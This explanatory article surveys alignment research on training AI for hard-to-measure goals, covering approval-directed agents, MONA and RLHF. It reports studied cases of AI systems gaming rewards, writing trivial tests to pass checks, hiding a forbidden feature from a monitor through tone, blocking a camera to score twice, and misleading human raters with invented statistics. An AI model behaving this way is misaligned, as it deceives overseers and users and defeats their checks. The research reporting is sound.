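# Research agendas for training AI on goals that people cannot easily measure

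## The problem these agendas were meant to solve

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and one of its central problems is how to train them on goals that people cannot easily measure. Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to raise the score. This works well when the score measures exactly what people want, as in a game of chess, but less well when the score is only correlated with what they want. There is no quick or easy way to score advice on a city's housing policy, or help for someone who is trying to make a decision.

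From the mid-2010s on, researchers proposed a series of methods for training AI on hard-to-measure goals. Paul Christiano worked on several of them at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. He also wrote a much-discussed account of what might happen if nobody solves the problem.

### Rewards and proxies

The standard way to train a system by trial and error is reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. Games suit this method because they come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, pointed out that ordinary work, such as answering emails, writing software or running a business, has no ready-made reward. The objective is available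 only indirectly, through the user's intentions.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. A computer can score a game of Go without help. Judging whether a car drives "well" requires a person. Designing a transit system or setting economic policy is harder to evaluate, because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to tell good work from bad. That person could wait for several years of economic growth data, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly. Christiano et al. call some of these tasks "beyond human scale".

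So developers have the system optimize a proxy in place of the goal, meaning something they can measure soon and that usually rises with the goal. Proxies are often fine as rough guides, but problems arise when a system optimizes them hard. Christiano and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is the satisfaction that users report, which is easy to collect and may well go along with long-term benefit to society. A system that maximizes it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Machine learning already had more ordinary examples in 2018. Leike and colleagues listed BLEU, a formula researchers used to grade machine translation, among several common measures that produce degenerate results when a system optimizes them directly.

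### You get what you measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future shaped by this weakness. The second part covers a separate worry, about systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano starts with the example of persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice. Someone could try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for whatever would move him. Either method works for any goal that is easy to measure within a short time.

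Now suppose the aim is to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants. Experiments on Bob can't answer that question. His adviser has to understand why the advice is good. Data still help, but the adviser needs some understanding to know what to learn from them.

Christiano lists other pairs like this: raising people's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well, increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources, and reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime. In each case, people already find the measurable goal easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning widens the difference because it can try an enormous number of strategies for any goal that gives a quick signal. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning,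 distinguishes goals by how long their outcomes take to appear. It is easy to gather data on what keeps people watching videos or what will happen in the next 30 minutes. Data on the effects of a vaccine or a policy over decades range from expensive to impossible to get.

In a hypothetical city, 10,000 burglaries happen each year, and victims report 60% of them. The city uses an AI system to advise the police and rewards it for fewer reports. The system can recommend one of two policies.

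| | Burglaries | Share that victims report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Policy A: discourage reporting | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Policy B: prevent burglaries | 8,000 | 60% | 4,800 |

The system picks Policy A. The number of reports is the number of burglaries times the share that victims report, so the system gets the same reward for a cut in either. Policy B prevents 2,000 burglaries, but at the same reporting rate it would have had to cut them by a third, to below 6,667, for the system to pick it.

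The proxy was harmless as long as nobody could do much to change the share of burglaries that got reported. If the only options had been patrol routes and better locks, fewer reports would always have meant fewer burglaries. A more powerful search does harm here because it finds options like Policy A.

The city could fix this by surveying households about burglaries every year, which would expose Policy A. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while, as people notice problems, improve the proxy and forbid particular abuses. But the survey is also a proxy, and a policy could improve its results without preventing burglaries, for example by making victims ashamed to admit they had left a window open. As the whole system grows more complex, the next fix becomes too hard for people to find by reasoning directly. They then use trial and error for that too, which again requires a measurable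 target.

He predicts that law enforcement will come to create a false sense of security, with failures hidden and complaints suppressed. Corporations will profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and when investors want to do good with the money, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They will actually get richer for a time, informed observers will disagree in good faith about whether life is improving, and a state that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

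Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. Proxies do break under hard optimization, and BLEU is a real if minor example. Christiano also predicts that patching will one day outgrow human ability and that AI help with the patching will not fix this, but he offers an argument for this forecast and no data. One reply, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, interprets the claim as saying that machine learning favours measurable goals much more strongly than human institutions do, and doubts that the scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about.

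### Would good reasoning carry over to slow tasks?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more specific objection. He had first taken the scenario to be about narrow tools that each optimize one metric. Christiano replied that he did not mean only such tools, and that he had in mind systems that understand the world in detail. Ngo then argued that such systems do not need trial and error to do a slow task, and that developers could hardly train them on slow tasks anyway because feedback takes months or years. He thought developers would more likely train a system to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then give it the slow ones, and that the skill might transfer. He compared this to a person who starts in an unfamiliar field, gets instructions in words, and soon understands subtle aims and can pursue those as well as the easily measured ones. He asked why an AI system would favor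 the aims that are easiest to measure.

Christiano granted that the system would know what it was doing. He was referring to trial and error by the developers, who do not understand how the system works inside and so select it by its results. They can only select for results that they can check. Transfer from short plans to long ones does not solve this problem. He listed several ways in which a system might go from plans of 100 days to plans of 10,000, such as running a short-term predictor over more steps, reasoning deductively about the longer span, or gathering money and influence today and planning the remaining days tomorrow. All of these lengthen the plan but can leave the goal unchanged. A system that had learned to lower burglary reports over a few months could become very good at lowering burglary reports over decades.

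Ngo thought that kind of carry-over unlikely. Lowering reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with lowering it over ten years, so training on one leaves the other badly underspecified. But a wide range of training tasks all involve a person giving an instruction, so he argued that the motive that carries over should be a general one of following instructions. Christiano replied that a person also rates the result of each task, so "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" fits the training data at least as well. When the rater can be fooled, that motive earns more reward than following instructions does. Ngo accepted this but noted that a system is bad at fooling people for most of its training, and he hoped that the motive to follow instructions would form before the system got better at it.

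They also disagreed about how much the checks on a finished system could differ from the feedback used to train it. Ngo argued that training feedback has to be cheap, whereas the evidence for deciding whether to release or withdraw a system can cost far more (another participant guessed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much) and cover longer periods. A system that never trained on the expensive checks has had little chance to learn to game them. Christiano expected a smaller gap. He thought it realistic to train on 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and he expected developers to keep searching for whatever does well on the expensive checks, which would make those checks targets too.

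Neither Christiano nor Ngo claimed to have settled the question. Their exchange took place when GPT-3 was the standard example of a large language model. Christiano called it a wide-open empirical question, and Ngo called some of his own intuitions very fuzzy. Asked for the odds that people get a good generalization if they really try, Christiano would defend a lower bound of 25% or 50% and an upper bound of 50% or 75%. His point that seems hardest to answer, which does not depend on those odds, is that a system with the wrong motive also produces results that look good over long periods. Developers therefore cannot easily run an experiment to show which training method produces the right motive.

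### What each agenda changes

In outline, the agendas all propose replacing the proxy with human judgment. The overseer is the person, or the person with AI helpers, whose judgments train or direct an AI system. In the burglary example, the overseer might be a police commissioner who rates each policy that the system proposes. She would reject Policy A if she understood it, but she might not if she rated it from a one-page summary at the end of a long day. Most of these agendas therefore aim for her considered judgment (also called reflective endorsement), meaning what she would conclude after enough time, information and careful thought.

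Considered judgment is slow, and training can take millions of examples. Distillation helps with the speed by training one model to quickly reproduce the answers of a slower system. If the commissioner and a team of AI assistants spend a week on each of several thousand policies, a distilled model can learn to give similar verdicts in seconds. Scalable oversight is the broader name for methods meant to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) discusses AI-assisted grading, debate and eliciting latent knowledge as approaches of this kind.

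Several of the agendas explicitly addressed the measurement problem. In iterated amplification, a person with AI helpers breaks a hard question into easier ones, and a model learns from the combined answer. Christiano and colleagues open their paper on it by warning that "using an easier-to-specify proxy can lead to poor performance or misaligned behavior". They describe debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, as another approach for questions where an expert cannot evaluate the answers directly. Recursive reward modelling uses AI systems from earlier rounds of training to help the user evaluate the next one. Leike and colleagues motivate it by saying that performance on real-world tasks "is not easily measurable". Process-based supervision rewards each step of the work that the overseer judges sound, whatever result it leads to. Ought's argument for it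 is that proxy objectives "don't fully distinguish 'things seem good' from 'things are good'".

Research on eliciting latent knowledge focuses on the overseer's evidence rather than the overseer's judgment. It aims to get a model to report what it represents internally about the world, including what the sensors miss. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the need for this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*: "some futures look great on camera but are actually catastrophically bad". Research that grew out of this work tries to detect tampered measurements and explain a model's inner workings.

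Two agendas fit the description more loosely. An approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest on reflection. Christiano proposed it mainly as an alternative to machines that pursue their own goals, because a small error in such a goal could be disastrous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces a hand-written score with a reward that a model learns from human ratings, so it can be used for tasks that people can judge but can't write a formula for.

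### Five tests

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described the bad choice facing an overseer who cannot follow an AI system's work. Suppose the system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do. Careful oversight can also add expense or reduce performance. Leike and colleagues ask that aligned training carry no penalty in cost or performance compared with other methods, because any penalty creates an incentive to build unaligned systems.

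The following five tests apply to each agenda in turn.

1. Can the overseer judge the work, in the sense of telling a good policy from a bad one when all the relevant facts are on the table?
2. Can the overseer see what happened, including the burglaries that nobody reported and anything else that the measurements leave out or that the system has an incentive to hide?
3. Does the trained system behave as intended outside training, on tasks, time spans and opportunities to cheat that it never met there?
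4. Is considered judgment the right target, so that a system which matched it perfectly would be doing what people ought to want from it?
5. Is the cost bearable, in human hours, computing power and lost performance, for a developer whose competitors can train on the proxy?

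## Approval-directed agents

Christiano set out the idea of approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay, *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If $R(a)$ is Hugh's rating of action $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, Arthur picks

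$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_a \, \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

The expectation is there because Arthur usually cannot tell exactly what Hugh would say.

Arthur, the agent, predicts how Hugh, the overseer, would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions himself and can oversee many agents. Arthur can make a choice in a second by predicting how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants and powerful computers.

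Arthur weighs possible ratings by their probability, so its choices depend on how Hugh rates. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Christiano suggests Hugh should either give a high rating only to the best choice given what Arthur knew, or penalize a wrong crossing far more than needless caution. If Hugh gave 0.995 for stopping, for instance, Arthur would stop.

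### The rule applied to the burglary example

Suppose the police commissioner takes Hugh's place, and a new Policy C discourages reporting, as Policy A does, but also falsifies the yearly household survey so that the commissioner never finds out. The ratings in this table are invented.

| | Reports next year | Rating she gives at the end of the year | Rating she would give now, after a week with the full plan |
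|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: discourage reporting | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Policy B: prevent burglaries | 4,800 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Policy C: discourage reporting and doctor the survey | 4,000 | 0.95 | 0 |

A system rewarded for fewer reports would pick A or C with no preference between them. A system that maximizes the rating it will receive picks C, because in December the commissioner sees a large fall in reports and a survey that seems to confirm it. An approval-directed agent uses the last column and picks B. The commissioner would reject Policy C today if she understood it, even though she would be pleased with its results in December.

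The rule also differs from maximizing the true goal. There may be a Policy D that would prevent even more burglaries, for reasons the commissioner could not understand in a week. A perfect burglary-minimizer would choose it, but an approval-directed agent would probably pass it over. Similarly, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

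### Short-term preferences on reflection

Christiano later used the term "act-based agents" for a wider group of designs that includes this one. Arbital's *Act based agents* says that they all focus on the short-term preferences the user would hold on reflection. "Short-term" describes what the preference is about, and "on reflection" describes how long the person thinks about it. A chess player's long-term preference is to win the game, while her short-term preference is for a particular next move. Her short-term preference on reflection is for the move she would pick after hours of analysis. That analysis looks many moves ahead, so the preference can depend on distant consequences even though it concerns only one move.

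In the burglary case, the agent therefore needs to predict what the commissioner would want it to recommend this morning. It does not need a goal such as "keep this city safe for thirty years", because she can consider those thirty years when she decides.

Christiano claims that such a system would "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially, the agent will do mediocre work, but it won't fight to protect a distorted version of his values. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would change the goal if they found it. Christiano pictures the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a wide crater of acceptable ones. An agent with only a vague understanding of people can still guess that they would not approve of being killed or manipulated, and that they would often like it to ask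 what to do. If the agent starts anywhere in the crater, its users can correct the remaining errors.

This is a good argument about sudden disasters, but it applies less to the slow decline described in *What failure looks like*. A tired commissioner who skims every proposal might approve Policy A. Nothing malicious would have happened, but burglary victims would still be worse off. Christiano expects people to notice such mistakes quickly unless Hugh deliberately approves actions that conceal them. But Policy A conceals its own failure, and Hugh could approve it without meaning to conceal anything.

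### Demski's analogy

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explained more clearly why it matters *when* the rating happens. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) begins with the familiar problem of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will get and acts to increase it. If it can rewrite the program that computes the reward, doing so is an effective way to increase its reward.

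An agent that can rewrite its own utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome, might make the function always output a high score. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The fix is to have the agent judge plans with its current utility function. If that function counts clean rooms, the plan "rewrite the function so that it always outputs a million" scores near zero because it produces no clean rooms.

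In the hard problem, the evaluator is a person instead of a program. An agent that maximizes a human's future evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human. Approval-directed agents apply the same approach as before, so the present human evaluates their plans. A plan to brainwash the human then gets a low score, because someone who has not been brainwashed dislikes the idea.

A utility function is code that an agent can run as often as it likes, but the agent cannot consult a human overseer that freely. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains two challenges that Demski raised. The first is that a useful system might need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, so a learned model has to replace the overseer, and its judgments may differ from the overseer's. The second is that the agent's reasoning now depends on the overseer's ability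 to evaluate plans. An agent inventing new nanotechnology may consider plans in terms that no living person understands, and a faithful model of a present-day human cannot evaluate them either.

### Objections and replies

Arthur still picks the action with the highest rating, so several critics doubted that approval-direction avoids the problems of goal-directed machines. *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of reading notes by Rice, collects versions of this objection. Suppose Arthur could simulate Hugh perfectly and show him a description of every possible action. If Arthur searched widely enough, it would find a description persuasive enough that Hugh would rate a terrible action highly. Demski's analogy does not help here, because the description would mislead the present Hugh while he is rating.

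One reply is that Arthur searches over single actions, so a ten-step scheme to deceive Hugh can go ahead only if every step earns a high rating by itself. Rice points out that this depends on what counts as one action. Moving a pen across a page is too small an action to contain a deception, but the commissioner's adviser might submit a 300-page policing plan as a single action, and that plan could contain one.

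Christiano's other reply is that Arthur's thinking could be approval-directed too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his judgment. But it is hard to see how to train a system to think this way. Developers mostly select systems by their outputs, and the Arbital essay acknowledges that an agent that maximized reported approval in tests need not do so elsewhere. Christiano later came to think that such training could probably produce approval-directed agents, and he made that case his main priority. The essay says the most important follow-up question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

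Another objection is that Hugh may not understand the action. Christiano answers that a careful Hugh gives low ratings to things he cannot follow, so the agent doesn't do them. Hugh can also ask for explanations, or rate smaller pieces of the work, such as how a chess program explores its options rather than its final move. This helps when an action is complicated, but it helps less when the agent knows something that Hugh doesn't, such as that the survey is false. Research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses that problem. Christiano also worries that letting the imagined Hugh reflect for very long could change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation, so Christiano prefers "what I would say after a few hours" at a desk under normal conditions.

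Christiano accepts that the quality of the agent Arthur's decisions is limited by his own ability or that of his overseer, Hugh, whichever is lower. He has two reasons to think this limit is tolerable. Hugh doesn't have to be as fast as Arthur, and it seems fine to Christiano if a person needs a few days to evaluate what the agent decided in seconds. Also, if Hugh can think in depth about each of billions of small decisions, the whole system can be much smarter than he is. To go beyond that, Hugh has to become a better overseer with help from earlier agents, which is the aim of iterated amplification.

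Christiano says that act-based agents have only as much foresight as the user, and that this is in some sense why they are robust. It is therefore hard to remove the limit on foresight and keep the safety. If a developer's competitors accept plans they don't understand, this limit will put the developer at the greatest disadvantage on the tasks where AI is most useful.

### Pride as an inner overseer

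Byrnes thinks that iterated amplification would never produce very powerful AI, but he wants to keep the approval idea, so he looks for it in human psychology. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to win Hugh's approval, and he might well succeed by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and the plan immediately feels bad.

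The imagined Hugh therefore plays the role of the present overseer in Demski's analogy. Byrnes attributes the feeling to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothesized part of the brain's built-in reward system. If he is right, at least one kind of general intelligence already uses something like the approval-directed approach, and developers of brain-like AI might be able to copy it.

Byrnes notes that the trick can fail, since Alex might still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride. Alex may also imagine Hugh inaccurately. One commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is good, and Byrnes did not claim to know. He says that the post contains no plan for aligning AI, and he leaves open whether human pride suggests a solution to either of Demski's challenges. His example seems more useful for traits such as honesty than for judging technical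 plans, since a physicist can take pride in meeting the standards of someone who knew no physics.

### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested a training method based on a similar idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar target. The method is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in an undesired way through several steps that only work together. For example, a system might doctor a survey in March to earn a good rating in December.

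At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes the reward now plus the expected rewards of all later steps:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

$T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. MONA removes the sum and maximizes only

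$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, the system works through a whole task, and the developers cut the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train on each step separately.

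Suppose the city's system proposes a longer crime-report form in March. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give that proposal credit for the fall in reports by December. Under MONA, the proposal's reward depends only on the commissioner's opinion of it in March. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model, MONA removes the system's incentive to influence later situations and rewards. The system still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, so a single misleading recommendation can still increase its reward.

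The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act like a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

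The second environment was a loan office with deliberately biased data. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. Cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that score by describing English applicants in a more negative tone than Welsh ones with the same finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, that model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and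 the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In the third test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but MONA agents did not. In another test, an agent that had always cheated stopped cheating after MONA training.

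### What the approval may depend on

In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried to make the approval more accurate. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from each summary, and its score became the approval for that summary. The cheating came back because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. They conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

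This counts against one of Christiano's suggestions. He includes the benefit of hindsight among the resources for the imagined Hugh, but hindsight brought the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar danger in approval from a prediction market. Traders might foresee that a summary with a hidden hint will earn a high reward and bid up its price without anyone mentioning the hint.

MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In theory, there can be no loss if the overseer has perfect foresight. If approval is based on an expert's expected results, MONA does at least as well as copying the expert. All three test environments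 had a flawed reward, so the experiments do not show how much performance MONA loses when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and patch. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests.

The one small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is an independent researcher's analysis of data that DeepMind released from its neural-network runs. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The analysis confirms the published result, but it involved no new training runs and did not cover the two language-model environments.

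DeepMind's approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which developers will not have for a goal they cannot measure. Heath then replaced that policy with simple models that learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. His best run with learned approval never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may be weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

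## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires much less of the overseer than approval-directed agents do. People compare pairs of outputs, usually in a hurry. A reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the AI system then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Developers have used versions of this method to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude. AI judges are increasingly replacing the human raters.

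### From video clips to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of the agent lasting one to two seconds each, and picked the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. While the agent practised, the researchers kept retraining a reward model on the growing set of comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

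The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The reward model gives each output $y$ a score $\hat r(y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which resembles the Elo system for rating chess players, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

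$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_1)}}{e^{\hat r(y_1)} + e^{\hat r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2))}}$$

Suppose the police commissioner compares advice recommending Policy B (prevent burglaries) with advice recommending Policy A (discourage reporting). The reward model scores them 2 and 1, so it predicts that she will pick B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to her choice. If she picks B, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks A, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises A's score relative to B's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

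The formula is a convenience and does not imply that human values are a single number. The pairs of answers that people compare determine what the scores capture. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a model about format and refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

With language models, developers start from a model that already writes well and penalize it for drifting away. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one, training maximizes

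$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is for moving them. The best solution gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$.

Suppose the starting model recommends Policy B 99% of the time and Policy C, which also falsifies the household survey, 1% of the time. The reward model has learned from raters who liked how C's results looked, so it scores C at 4 and B at 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model recommends C about 7% of the time. With $\lambda = 1/3$, it recommends C about 80% of the time. The penalty therefore limits how far training can shift the model towards an output the reward model overrates, but it does not correct the overrating.

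### What remains of the approval idea

As in Christiano's earlier proposal, a person's judgment defines the goal in RLHF, and a learned model stands in for that person so that the system can get millions of ratings. RLHF drops the proposal's long reflection before the agent acts. Instead, contractors spent a few seconds judging clips of what the agent had already done.

The difference in timing is smaller for written advice. A rater who compares two recommendations judges them before anyone carries them out, much as MONA requires. But when a system works for hours on a computer and the rater sees only the finished product, the rating depends on how the results look, and Policy C does well.

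RLHF also searches hard for outputs that the reward model rates highly, a kind of search that Christiano hoped an approval-directed agent would avoid. The search can find outputs that the reward model rates higher than the raters would, or that the raters approve of quickly but would rate lower on reflection. Training the reward model on more comparisons can help it match the raters' judgments, but it will also learn their mistakes.

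### Over-optimizing the reward model

In the 2017 experiments, a reward model captured only part of its raters' preferences. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

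In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this kind of failure grows. Because human ratings are expensive, they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

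One way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its data. For reinforcement learning, the formula is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score continues to climb.

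With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ reaches its highest gold score of 1 at about 150 answers. Generating more answers than that uses more computing and makes the chosen answer worse, with the score falling to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over chance. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

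Some later methods train directly on comparisons without building a separate reward model, but they do not avoid the problem. Using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

Gao's team found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. If raters make $M$ comparisons, the trained model may drift by at most $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, then the average gain in true quality is at most

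$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller limit determines the result. A developer who allows more drift than about $\log(pM)$ gains nothing in this model and risks over-optimizing. Because of the logarithm, additional data also helps much less than one might hope. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold rater and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Their curve, based on the square root of a logarithm, fitted the peak gold scores well, and much better than a straight line did. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy ratings, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

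All of these experiments use another AI model's ratings as the final measure of quality. They show how a system can learn to score better with a reward model than with the rater that the reward model imitates, but they cannot test whether the rater's judgments were right.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts.

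The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and the other on evaluations of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because they had noticed that the students mostly wrote simple tests.

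| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

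Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed questions cannot explain the rise in approval.

The trained reading models invented more plausible statistics and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests.

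Wen and colleagues had not asked the models to mislead anyone. When they trained on the correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs fooled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem and that RLHF can work when the reward is accurate.

The study used small models with about 7 billion parameters, and its raters had three minutes, which is too short for most people to read a passage of some 5,000 tokens. More careful raters would probably have made fewer mistakes. But the conditions are still somewhat realistic, since developers also learn from anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison.

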